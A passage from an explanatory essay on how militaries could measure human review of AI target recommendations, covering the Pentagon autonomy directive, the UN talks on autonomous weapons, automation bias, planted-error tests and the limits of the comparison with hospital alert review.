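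The directive also excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. This could leave out software that only recommends targets, which has raised most of the concern about human review. Tan similarly finds it unclear where AI agents that would propose whole courses of action to a commander fit in the Pentagon's categories.

The text of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons may have changed. A White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it and placed accountability for military AI within the chain of command, not with outside regulators (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). On July 24, 2026, Tan described the Pentagon as partway through a 90-day review, which should have ended by late October. The Senate Armed Services Committee also included the phrase about appropriate human judgment in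 its draft of the annual defense bill, which it finished on June 10 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). If Congress passed the bill, the standard would have more legal force but would be no more precise.

The non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy urges states to train people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin. They also quote a May 2025 draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

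The UN wording demands more than the declaration's, because a state can hold a training course without learning whether it worked, but it has to test people on errors to detect automation bias. The UN wording is still a draft, though the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that 128 states agreed, at a conference that ended on November 21, to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. Nearly 100 countries had wanted negotiations on a binding ban. The broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and adds that the agreement leaves open whether future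 measures will be binding. An instrument on autonomous weapons also might not cover target lists that people approve.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Reviewing targets differs from reviewing prescriptions because an enemy tries to deceive the reviewer. Enemies hide weapons, set out decoys and change their habits after each strike, so a unit that caught 95% of planted errors in last year's exercise might catch far fewer of this year's. Probasco and colleagues point out that models fail when conditions change, even without an enemy. In 2020, the pandemic disrupted software that had been good at predicting shopping and traffic. In war, conditions change partly because the enemy wants the software to fail. The teams that design planted errors should therefore include specialists in deception, and units would need to repeat the tests often. A hospital can publish its rules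 for suppressing alerts, but if an army published its rules for when a target gets less scrutiny, the enemy might learn how to make civilians look like a routine target or soldiers look like civilians.

Military auditors will also be less sure of the truth than doctors with a patient's chart. Suppose 20 of 1,000 approved targets were wrong, and auditors find all 20 but also misclassify 5% of the correct ones as errors. They would report 69 errors, more than three times the true number, because 49 of those targets were actually correct. Auditors could instead undercount errors if they assumed that everyone who died in a strike was a fighter. Planted errors avoid this uncertainty, but they cover only mistakes that somebody thought of in advance.

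Secrecy limits who can learn from these measurements. Researchers could compare Leuven with Boston because both hospitals published their figures. An army has good reason to hide which images its software misidentifies, but less reason to hide how many recommendations its officers reviewed, how many they rejected and what share of planted errors they caught. Even so, publishing a low catch rate might encourage an enemy to try more decoys. Inspectors with security clearance could see the details and publish totals. Probasco and colleagues argue that militaries should release at least some reports of AI failures, partly so that others can avoid repeating them. If accountability stays entirely within the chain of command, the officers who want more targets may also be the ones who evaluate the review.

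Some decisions leave no time to consult a second source or write down a blind judgment. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute, and Army guidance from 2002 warned that decisions about ballistic missiles allow very little time. Santoro's argument is strongest here, because the choices that matter are the ones commanders make beforehand about where the weapon may fire, what it may fire at and when a crew should switch it out of automatic mode. The directive already exempts human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles from the senior review it requires for most other autonomous weapons, provided they fire at objects such as missiles.

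That exemption makes sense for an incoming missile, because a pilot who swerves at a false warning has usually lost little, but it is a poor precedent for approving a list of buildings as targets. Speed does save lives in some offensive operations. The Washington Institute cites a general who said that AI had cut the time to get intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made American crews safer. But an officer who approves a building in 20 seconds saves a few minutes on a target that, in many cases, would still have been there after a longer review.

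Hospitals can often correct an override before the drug does any harm. They can also try a new alert on real patients and withdraw it if it causes trouble. A strike on the wrong building can't be undone, so an army that relies on real mistakes to find weaknesses in its review will find them only after people have been killed.
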